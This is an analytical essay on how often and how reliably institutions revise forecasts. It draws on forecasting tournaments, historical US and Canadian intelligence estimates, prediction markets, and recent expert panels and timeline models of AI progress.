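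Lowering a forecast week by week worsens a forecaster's score if the event then happens. One question, which opened in September 2011, asked whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, about the historical rate, and gradually lowered their forecasts. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A single result like this doesn't show that the teams were wrong to lower their forecasts.

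A training experiment comes closest to a causal test. About half of the participants, chosen at random, took a course of up to an hour, which improved their accuracy by roughly 8 to 10% in each season. They also revised their forecasts in steps that were 12% smaller and revised 15% more often, although chance could explain the difference in frequency. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that more frequent revision accounted for 17% of the training's benefit (uncertainty range −2% to 35%) and smaller steps for 29% (9% to 55%). These estimates are less certain than the effect of the training itself because they assume that no unmeasured trait, such as diligence, affected both people's revision habits and their accuracy.

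The course taught people to average conflicting sources and to start from historical frequencies, but it did not tell them to revise in small steps. Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes* gives the example of asking how often the US presidential candidate who leads the polls in mid-October goes on to win. The experiment is good evidence for teaching such methods, but only weak evidence for revising more often. Settling whether frequent revision improves accuracy would take a trial that randomly assigns forecasters to review their forecasts either weekly or monthly.

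### What an institution can copy

An institution that wants a standing panel of forecasters has firmer evidence on how to organise it. Mellers and colleagues compared people by when they made a forecast, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. These are the average Brier scores for the second year:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
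| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among forecasters without training, working in a team reduced error by 17% in the first week and by 38% in the last. Team members shared news articles and explained their reasoning, and those who commented more were more accurate. The benefits of teams and training remained after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how many forecasts people made and when they started, so more frequent revision does not fully explain them.

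Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last week. For an institution that has to order safeguards early, that early accuracy may be more useful than any change to its revision schedule. The table doesn't show how much of the superforecasters' accuracy came from talent and how much came from working with one another.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists and superforecasters barely changed each other's views in four months of debate about threats to humanity, including AI.

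Accuracy also depends on how an institution combines its panel's forecasts. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. Prices in a prediction market were more accurate than a simple average of forecasts. Team forecasts beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, and corrected the average for systematic errors. The teams' advantage was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time.

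*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a later season, the best formula for combining ordinary teams' forecasts used only the most recent 20% on each question. For superforecasters it used 53 to 73%, presumably because they kept their forecasts up to date. Even answers that people rated 100% likely were right only about 70% of the time when the forecast was made in the first fifth of a question's life, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. A panel that rarely revises its forecasts may therefore have far fewer useful members than its size suggests.

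A small group of good forecasters can be more accurate than a larger group of ordinary ones. The combined forecasts of 139 superforecasters in teams scored 0.156, against 0.203 for 430 ordinary team members (lower is better). Even a plain average of the superforecasters' forecasts beat the best formula for combining the larger group's forecasts by 15%. But finding the superforecasters took thousands of volunteers, hundreds of questions and several years. An institution that forecasts only a few distant AI thresholds can't identify its best forecasters from those questions alone. It would have to recruit people with good records elsewhere, or give its staff many short-term questions.

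An AI company should be more careful about copying the last step in the formula, which pushes the group's average away from 50%. The setting for ordinary teams raises an average of 70% to 78% and lowers one of 10% to less than 4%. The researchers chose this setting because it improved scores on past political questions. For a dangerous AI capability, it could make a risk that the company ought to act on look negligible.

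### From three months to several years

Most questions about dangerous AI capabilities run for years, and it's not obvious how to apply the tournament's revision rates to them. Superforecasters made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question, and questions lasted 110 days on average, so they made about one forecast every three weeks. At that rate, a four-year question would need nearly 70 forecasts. If the right number is about five per question regardless of length, one forecast every nine or ten months would be enough. The tournament data can't show which is correct, because nearly all of the questions closed within a year or so. The right frequency probably depends on how fast useful evidence arrives.

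The benefit of frequent revision was also largest late in a question. Forecasters who were one standard deviation above average in how often they revised scored about 0.04 standard deviations better in the first third of the time a question was open, 0.09 in the middle third and 0.12 in the final third. A company that needs 13 months' notice can do little with a forecast that becomes accurate in the last few weeks before a model crosses a threshold.

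Evidence in the tournament mostly arrived in small pieces, such as shifts in public mood or new economic figures. Atanasov and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold where evidence arrives in a few large pieces, as in clinical drug trials. Evidence about AI progress arrives in both ways, so a forecaster used to making small revisions might revise too little after a major model release.

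Little evidence exists on forecasts that reach many years ahead. A review by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, quoted in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to check and rarely came with probabilities. Tetlock's earlier research on expert political judgment found that accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead, from one to five years, but it did not test whether forecasting becomes futile beyond five years.

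Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored longer-range forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked a few dozen people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 the team could score the answers. The scores below use the 0-to-1 scale, so they must be doubled to compare them with the others in this section. The "base rate" columns show the score from always forecasting the rate at which such changes actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

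| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: all | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors at least doubled between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts. Some of that increase is unavoidable because more borders change in 25 years than in 5. Comparing the forecasters' error with the base rate's adjusts for this. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was still about half the base rate's at 25 years.

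How quickly accuracy declines therefore depends on the subject, and so does the value of expertise. Specialists on border disputes did no better than other educated forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb follows engineering principles that people understand much better than the causes of border changes. By the same reasoning, forecasts of computing power might stay accurate further ahead than forecasts of when a model will cross a particular threshold, though that is a guess.

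The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only some of them were specialists. They spent about a minute on each country. The researchers picked subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, so AI forecasts may lose accuracy much sooner. The scores come from single forecasts, so we can't tell from them whether regular revision would have helped.

The forecasters also tended to give too little weight to the passage of time. A constant risk that adds up to 20% over 5 years comes to 36% over 10 and 67% over 25. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first 5 years raised their later estimates by less than a constant risk would imply. An institution can easily check for this mistake by asking its panel about several dates at once.

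Rare disasters make it harder to tell who is good at forecasting. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but a single attack would have reversed the ranking. For such questions, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a disaster occurs, someone who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 on the 0-to-1 scale, not much worse than the 0.81 of someone who gave it 10%. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the first forecaster's score is twice as bad.

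## Intelligence estimates: what decades of official forecasting show

Unlike the tournament volunteers, intelligence agencies forecast for people who have to act, often about weapons that a rival is trying to hide. Their declassified papers cover forecasts made years in advance, who was responsible for them, and what happened when they were wrong.

### How an agency divides the work

The most formal US intelligence product is the National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' agreed judgment on a question of national policy. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted these estimates, wrote in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that it produced 50 to 80 a year. Some subjects, such as Soviet long-range weapons, came up on a regular schedule, about once a year.

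When the agencies needed an estimate before the next regular one was due, they wrote a special estimate, which a later regular one could absorb. The 1958 *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet missiles, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, replaced both the regular estimate of March 1957 and a special one from that December. The agencies also issued short updates to a standing estimate when they had new evidence. In one update, also published by the Office of the Historian, they confirmed most of their November 1959 missile estimate after six months, refined some of it and replaced its summary tables.

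Current intelligence came closest to a rolling schedule. A separate staff handled incoming reports almost minute by minute and sent out about ten thousand items a year. These items contained news, but nobody restated the forecast with each one, so a policymaker who wanted a current probability had to combine last month's estimate with this week's reports.

Warning staffs work from lists of indicators, which are steps a hostile government would probably take before an attack, such as moving troops to a border. They watch for these continuously but start a reassessment only when enough of them appear.

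Kent's board began every working day by asking whether new information required it to revise a standing estimate. For a revision, the subject had to be of considerable current importance, and the new evidence had to be firm and point to a significant departure from the earlier judgment. Kent would not normally reopen an estimate to change "probably" to "almost certainly". On a scale he proposed for such words, that change is from about 75% to about 93%, so a forecast could be about 18 percentage points out of date without being revised.

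This is a threshold rule like the one Åström and Bernhardsson studied, which makes sense when revisions take a lot of work. A full estimate went through eight or more stages of drafting and review, and Kent feared that with a lower threshold, the board would have to reopen estimates almost daily. But the rule also kept the probabilities in the document fixed, even though changing them would have taken very little work.

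### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in the summer of 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. Over the next four years, US agencies repeatedly forecast how many of these missiles the Soviets would have. The expected Soviet lead, known as the "missile gap", became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. These are the main figures from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a set of internal papers:

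| Date of estimate | Soviet force around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

Even the last figure was somewhat too high. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the Soviets had deployed two missiles by the end of 1960.

Part of the first drop came from a change in what the agencies were forecasting. Until January 1960, they forecast how many missiles the Soviets could deploy, and then they began to forecast how many the Soviets probably would deploy. The estimators also lowered their early figures slowly on purpose, intending to make "relatively gradual adjustments", according to the CIA's history. That stated plan is good evidence that they were updating too slowly, though the decline alone would prove little.

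The agencies disagreed about how many launchers the Soviet Union would have. The February 1960 estimate, in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, records that Army and Navy intelligence expected about 140 in mid-1961, while the Air Force expected 185. Even the lowest forecast was more than five times too high, so neither averaging the forecasts nor picking the best forecaster would have fixed the error.

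All of them assumed a large and steady build-up, because the Soviets were capable of one and seemed to have good reasons for it. The CIA later concluded that the Soviets had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first model and continue work on a second. British analysts had much the same evidence but estimated these missiles more accurately, which suggests that the American errors came from assumptions as well as a lack of evidence.

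Revising forecasts more often did not help while the evidence stayed the same. In August 1960, six months after the February estimate, the agencies reported that they had re-examined all their evidence and could not positively identify a single operational launch site (Office of the Historian, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*). Yet the CIA director's preferred forecast for mid-1963 was 400 launchers, the middle of February's range of 350 to 450.

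The Army's intelligence chief objected that the agencies were throwing away negative evidence. The majority view was that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not show that there was no deployment. That is right for a single weak search, but weak searches add up. Suppose that analysts are 80% sure of a large programme, and that each search has a 30% chance of finding a site if the programme exists:

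- After one failed search: 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2) = 74%
- After five failed searches: 0.8 × 0.7⁵ / (0.8 × 0.7⁵ + 0.2) = 40%

The calculation assumes that each search covers a new area. US agencies could not effectively monitor most of the Soviet Union, so the real chance of finding a site may have been far below 30%. Still, a team that had to write down a new probability after every search would have had to state how much each failed search changed its estimate.

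The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* attributes the correction to better evidence from aerial and satellite photography. The agencies had approved a regular estimate on June 7, 1961, according to the cover of the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). They issued sharply lower figures that September rather than wait for the next regular estimate.

From then on, the CIA could count existing launchers accurately and forecast a short way ahead, but longer forecasts remained difficult. According to the Wilson Center, the problems with the estimates from the mid-1960s included unexpected growth in Soviet forces. In a later estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, the agencies expected 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. The Soviets therefore built a force of the size forecast for 1961, but up to three years late.

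The estimators knew how weak their evidence was. In a draft briefing note of February 1961, reproduced in the CIA's history, Kent wrote that they would have preferred to give no numbers for Soviet missile production and deployment. But they felt they had to give some, because the threat was so serious and US defence planners needed figures. Planners with long lead times can't wait for good evidence, but they need to know when a number rests mostly on assumptions.

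### Cuba, September 1962

In the summer of 1962, Soviet arms deliveries to Cuba rose steeply, and the US agencies responded with a special estimate, which they approved on September 19. They judged that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. Medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but the agencies thought that deploying them would not fit Soviet practice or policy, and that a submarine base was more likely. On October 14, a US spy plane photographed the missile sites. The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* calls this one of the greatest estimating blunders in the history of US intelligence.

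The build-up triggered the right question while the missiles were on their way, but the agencies had no direct evidence to answer it with. The CIA's inspector general later went through more than a thousand reports that human observers had made over six months, and found eight that could relate to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of them should have made the estimators reconsider, but none of those had arrived by September 19. So the estimators reasoned from the Soviets' caution in earlier crises. Kent admitted that they could not believe the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would make such a mistake.

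Kent thought that updating the estimate more often in the weeks that followed would not have helped. By early October, the new reports would have justified softening "highly unlikely" and adding a sentence or two about a possible threat, but he doubted that these changes would have moved senior officials to drastic action. Those officials were also already receiving the reports as current intelligence.

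Kent's defence looks weaker when the probabilities are worked out. Suppose that "highly unlikely" meant 10%, and that three independent reports followed. If each report was 1.25 times as likely with missiles in Cuba as without them, the probability of missiles rises to 18%. If each was twice as likely, it rises to 47%. Aerial photographs had repeatedly proved ground observers wrong, so the lower figure is easier to defend. An 18% chance would not justify a naval blockade, but it might justify more reconnaissance flights. Kent considered only whether a revision would have set off a crisis response, but forecasts can also guide less drastic steps.

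Kent also rejected always assuming the worst, because he thought officials would either stop listening to the warnings or be frightened into bad decisions. He was confident that the estimators had weighed the evidence with open minds. But Michael Douglas Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, concludes from the case that knowing about mental traps does not keep analysts from falling into them.

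### How accurate are ordinary intelligence forecasts?

Famous failures are poor evidence of an agency's usual accuracy. The best data come from Canada, where one division of the government's strategic intelligence unit gave its forecasts numerical probabilities in internal drafts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

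In 94% of cases, the analysts were on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.074 on the scale from 0 to 1. Mandel and Barnes split it into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The variance, 0.240, is the score a forecaster would get by always forecasting the base rate. Discrimination measures how well the analysts separated events that happened from events that did not. Their discrimination accounted for 76% of the variance, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Tetlock's earlier research. On another common measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the analysts scored 0.94. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the actual frequencies. The typical gap was 12.7 percentage points.

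Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Events that the analysts called likely happened even more often than they had predicted, and events they called unlikely happened even less often. They were most underconfident on difficult questions, and more underconfident on questions that mattered to policymakers than on other questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability to sceptical readers makes analysts cautious.

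An agency that knows about such a bias can correct it. Mandel and Barnes moved each forecast to a more extreme point on the unit's own scale, so that 75% became 90% and 25% became 10%. This cut the typical gap from 12.7 points to 4.6. But it also turned 10% into zero, a larger change than the tournament formula's, which lowers 10% to less than 4%. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying this correction.

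Discrimination and underconfidence did not differ significantly between forecasts covering less than six months and those covering more. This is weak evidence about longer forecasts, since 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year. The study also can't show whether revising forecasts improved their accuracy, because Mandel and Barnes counted only the first instance of a judgment that appeared several times.

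Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, objected that the questions may have been easy. On more than half of them, the analysts gave a probability within 10 percentage points of certainty and were right. Experts had rated the questions' difficulty after the fact, when outcomes tend to look more predictable than they were. Tetlock and Mellers added that their best teams in the Good Judgment Project had similar scores over similar periods.

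Mandel and Barnes answered with a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), which covered 3,622 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". The researchers could translate 2,013 of them into numbers and score them, and again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. Forecasts of 5% or less and 95% or more discriminated less well than the others, the opposite of what would be expected if easy questions explained the results. The reports' key judgments, which policymakers are most likely to read, were as accurate as the rest.

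This makes it unlikely that the analysts did well because they made easy predictions, but it doesn't show how well they would forecast a new technology five years ahead. The other 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, were worded too vaguely to score.

### A rolling market against written reports

US intelligence agencies have also run an internal prediction market, where several hundred analysts regularly trade points on questions about world events. The price of a share serves as a probability forecast that updates with every trade. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market with 41 written reports by teams of leading analysts.

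The intelligence reports contained few numbers. Stastny and Lehner turned passages from them into 99 questions and posted these on a prediction market. They also asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and infer the probability implied for each question, then compared each answer with the market price on the same day. The probabilities inferred from the reports missed the outcome by an average of 41.6 percentage points, while the market's probabilities missed by 30.2.

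The market had fresher information, because its questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers also asked the readers what each report implied in light of later events. The average error fell only from 41.6 to 39.4 points, which closed about a fifth of the gap. The market's lead was also smallest on the questions with the longest delays, where old information should have hurt the reports most.

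Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputed the comparison. The readers had also given their own forecasts before and after reading each report, and Mandel calculated Brier scores for all of them (0 to 1, lower is better):

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading | 0.194 |
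| Inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Inferred from the report and later news | 0.238 |
| Readers' own, after reading | 0.150 |

Individual readers were about as accurate as the market before reading the report. After reading it, they did slightly better than the market, though the difference could be due to chance. Their inferences were also strongly related to their own opinions. Readers whose own forecasts were poor tended to infer poor forecasts from the reports, so the study may have measured the readers as much as the reports. Mandel also points out that market participants choose which questions to forecast and when to update. Analysts who write reports are usually assigned their topics and may have no chance to revise.

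The study therefore can't settle whether a rolling market is more accurate than periodic reports, but it gives better evidence about which is clearer. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the probabilities they inferred from the reports differed by 50 percentage points or more. One official could take a report to mean 20% and another 70%, whereas everyone who looked at the market on the same day saw the same number.

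Some readers apparently learned from the reports' explanations while rejecting their conclusions. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the forecast they thought the report implied, and in 32 of these the reader's own forecast improved. An agency could keep a rolling probability for each important question and write a periodic report to explain the causes.

### Who owns the estimate, and who keeps score

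Congress created the CIA in 1947 with the attack on Pearl Harbor in mind. Various parts of the government had held information that could have warned of the attack, but nobody had put it together. Kent (1976), in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate*, quotes the agency's general counsel, who recalled that Congress wanted to make one person responsible rather than a board or committee. The director of central intelligence was therefore responsible for every national estimate. Other agencies could argue and add a dissenting footnote, but they could not outvote the director.

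Naming an owner for an estimate doesn't guarantee that the owner is involved in it. In September 1962 John McCone, the director of central intelligence, suspected that Soviet missiles were on their way to Cuba. When the estimate that concluded otherwise went out, he was on honeymoon in France and a deputy was acting as director.

The founders of this system also wanted to keep estimators apart from the departments that make policy. Walter Bedell Smith, the director who introduced the estimates in 1950, wanted them to come from an agency whose objectivity nobody could question. A department that buys weapons has a stake in how threatening the enemy looks. The Air Force consistently gave higher missile figures than the other services and stood to benefit from them, though the Arms Control Association cautions that the Air Force's motives are hard to establish. An AI company creates a similar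 conflict of interest when it lets the team launching a model also forecast the model's dangers.

Separation also has a drawback. During the missile gap debate, US intelligence forecast Soviet forces but did not compare them with American ones. Politicians and journalists made the comparison instead, often between the number of missiles the Soviets might build and the number the United States planned to build.

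Consensus drafting made the estimates slow to change, because altering one important number could mean taking the paper through every agency again. It also made them less definite. In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a missile forecast, so they printed three illustrative programmes, with 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963, and each agency recorded which one it preferred. Defence planners could therefore find official support for very different budgets.

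The Canadian forecasts were accurate even though managers and often other experts also reviewed them, so review by colleagues is not in itself the problem. The Canadian analysts also attached a number to each forecast, which made it possible to check them later. But they left the numbers out of the finished reports, so policymakers had to guess what the words meant. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that this guessing substantially reduces the accuracy of the forecasts as readers understand them.

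Mandel and Irwin also report that most intelligence organisations do not systematically track their accuracy, so they do not know how good their forecasts are or in which direction they are biased. US agencies tried to track theirs from 1955 to 1962 by writing about 150 reviews of past estimates, but the reviews contained no scores and the programme faded out. Abbot Smith concedes in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that the usual answer to questions about the estimators' score was vague and unconvincing. The CIA's *1967's Estimative Record* later reviewed that year's estimates after five years, but its reviewers left out judgments that were hard to evaluate and acknowledged that their verdicts were subjective.

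An agency that doesn't score its forecasts learns mainly from its public failures. Tetlock and Mellers write that analysts usually raise the alarm more readily after being blamed for missing an event and hold back after a false alarm. Neither change makes them better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

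## What repeated forecasts of AI progress show

Most intelligence agencies don't score their forecasts, but a few groups now publish repeated, numerical forecasts of AI progress that anyone can check. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, runs the largest effort. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel, LEAP, in which 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

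The schedule is monthly, but each survey covers a new theme, such as robotics or security. The panel did not revisit a question until its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, which the institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That question asks how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists spread their probability over the levels, which gives each person an expected level. The table shows the average for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

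| Group | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Although these averages are small, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered it by that much. Some of them had presumably learned something in the nine months between surveys, and others may have answered differently just because it was a different day. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that asking the same panel repeatedly may help distinguish real updating from noise. Two surveys nine months apart aren't enough to do that. The institute could ask some panellists the same question twice within a fortnight, when little has happened, and see how much their answers vary.

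### Forecasts that events overtook

Respondents to the eighth survey also forecast the longest task time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

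Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), that was METR's old estimate of the long-run trend, although METR had noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be three to five months. With a four-month doubling time, the year-end figure would be about 6.4 hours. So the median expert apparently expected the older, slower trend to return.

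On another question, the experts gave an even chance that a model would reach 8 hours, at the same success rate, by 2030. This answer is harder to explain, because going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at the end of 2030 requires only 1.2 doublings in four years, or one every 39 months. Medians from separate questions need not match any one person's beliefs, and some experts may have expected a slowdown. Still, an institution can run this kind of consistency check on its own panel as soon as the answers are in.

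A few months earlier, forecasts for a coding test had been further off. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

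But a reader commented below the report that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while each of the previous top four models had solved one. A model with a true success rate of 14% would get five or more right about 5% of the time, and the question counted the best score of any model, which made a lucky high score more likely. The forecasts were probably too low, but by less than the five years suggest.

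Panellists also forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. The median forecasts were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, 2026). In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled humans, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). The question of when AI will beat the humans therefore remains unresolved. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that many respondents who expected an early win thought it would mean little. The human baseline dates from 2024, and many questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and sports. Several AI systems are also tested every two weeks, so one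 may beat the human score by chance.

These cases exaggerate how far the panel lags behind events. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low in May, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. Errors found early will therefore be mostly underestimates, and the 2026 questions can't be scored fairly until January 2027.

The exact wording of a question can also leave a forecast unresolved after a very similar event. In the ninth survey, which closed on June 10, 2026, the median expert gave an even chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute's report on that survey, explains that this did not count because the models had already been released. A government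 deciding whether to prepare for such interventions would learn little from the question still being unresolved.

### The 2022 tournament, scored

The institute's older project avoids the problem of early results because its questions had fixed dates that have now passed. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, by Williams's count, forecast threats to humanity and debated them. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

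| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On each of the four questions, the experts assigned the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this treats the questions as independent. All four outcomes reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so they provide little more evidence than one observation would. A factor of perhaps three or four is more reasonable.

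Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. One reason is that the experts also expected more progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The median expert forecast that facilities would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it, or because they were optimistic about technology in general and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI. Four related questions are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

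Individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. A trend line takes almost no work to update, so any institution that pays for a panel should publish one alongside the panel's forecast and check which is more accurate.

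The tournament's organisers found no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views of long-term risk. They had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views of long-term risk deserve more trust.

### One group's forecast, revised three times

Surveys show how opinions changed but reveal little about why. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasting model and the reasons for each revision. The model's main milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

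**December 2025: a rebuilt model.** AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's model of that April. For a slightly stronger milestone, the "superhuman coder", the central estimate moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group divided these five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Early AI systems speed up AI research less | 2 years |
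| New estimates of various parameters | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labour | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the delay (included in the parameters row) came from models' measured time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Much of the rest came from correcting mistakes in the old model, which contained a bug and assumed, without the modellers noticing, that software research does not get harder as it advances. Someone who saw only the two dates would probably have concluded that AI progress had slowed sharply.

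Mistakes like these justify revising a forecast, but no outside event would have exposed them. A team that revises only when new AI models are released could keep a faulty forecast for years, so it also needs to review its method at regular intervals, even when its triggers for revision work well.

The forecast still depends heavily on the model's structure. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that changing one of the model's 33 parameters can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had already distrusted the old model. When that model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, Lifland's own median was 2030.

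Three months later, the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group cited results from new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

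A rough calculation shows how much each of these two changes matters. It starts from the 1.5-hour result of April 2026, counts 2,000 working hours to a year and ignores the rest of the model:

- Three years of work is 12 doublings away, which takes 66 months at the old pace and 48 at the new one.
- One year of work is 10.4 doublings away, which takes about 42 months at the new pace.

About three quarters of the change comes from the faster estimated pace of progress and a quarter from Kokotajlo's judgment that a shorter time horizon is enough. The estimated pace rose partly because METR had added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones, which increased the estimate even for models it had already measured.

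The group had tentatively planned to revise its forecasts every quarter, but its second-quarter AI Futures Project post came out late, which the forecasters put down to other publications and the work of changing the model. The forecast dates moved slightly earlier. The forecasters could now also use the model to estimate when the automated coder would arrive based on AI companies' revenue or on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. These two methods and the existing one, based on time horizon, gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging but noted that their existing views might have influenced their choice of inputs.

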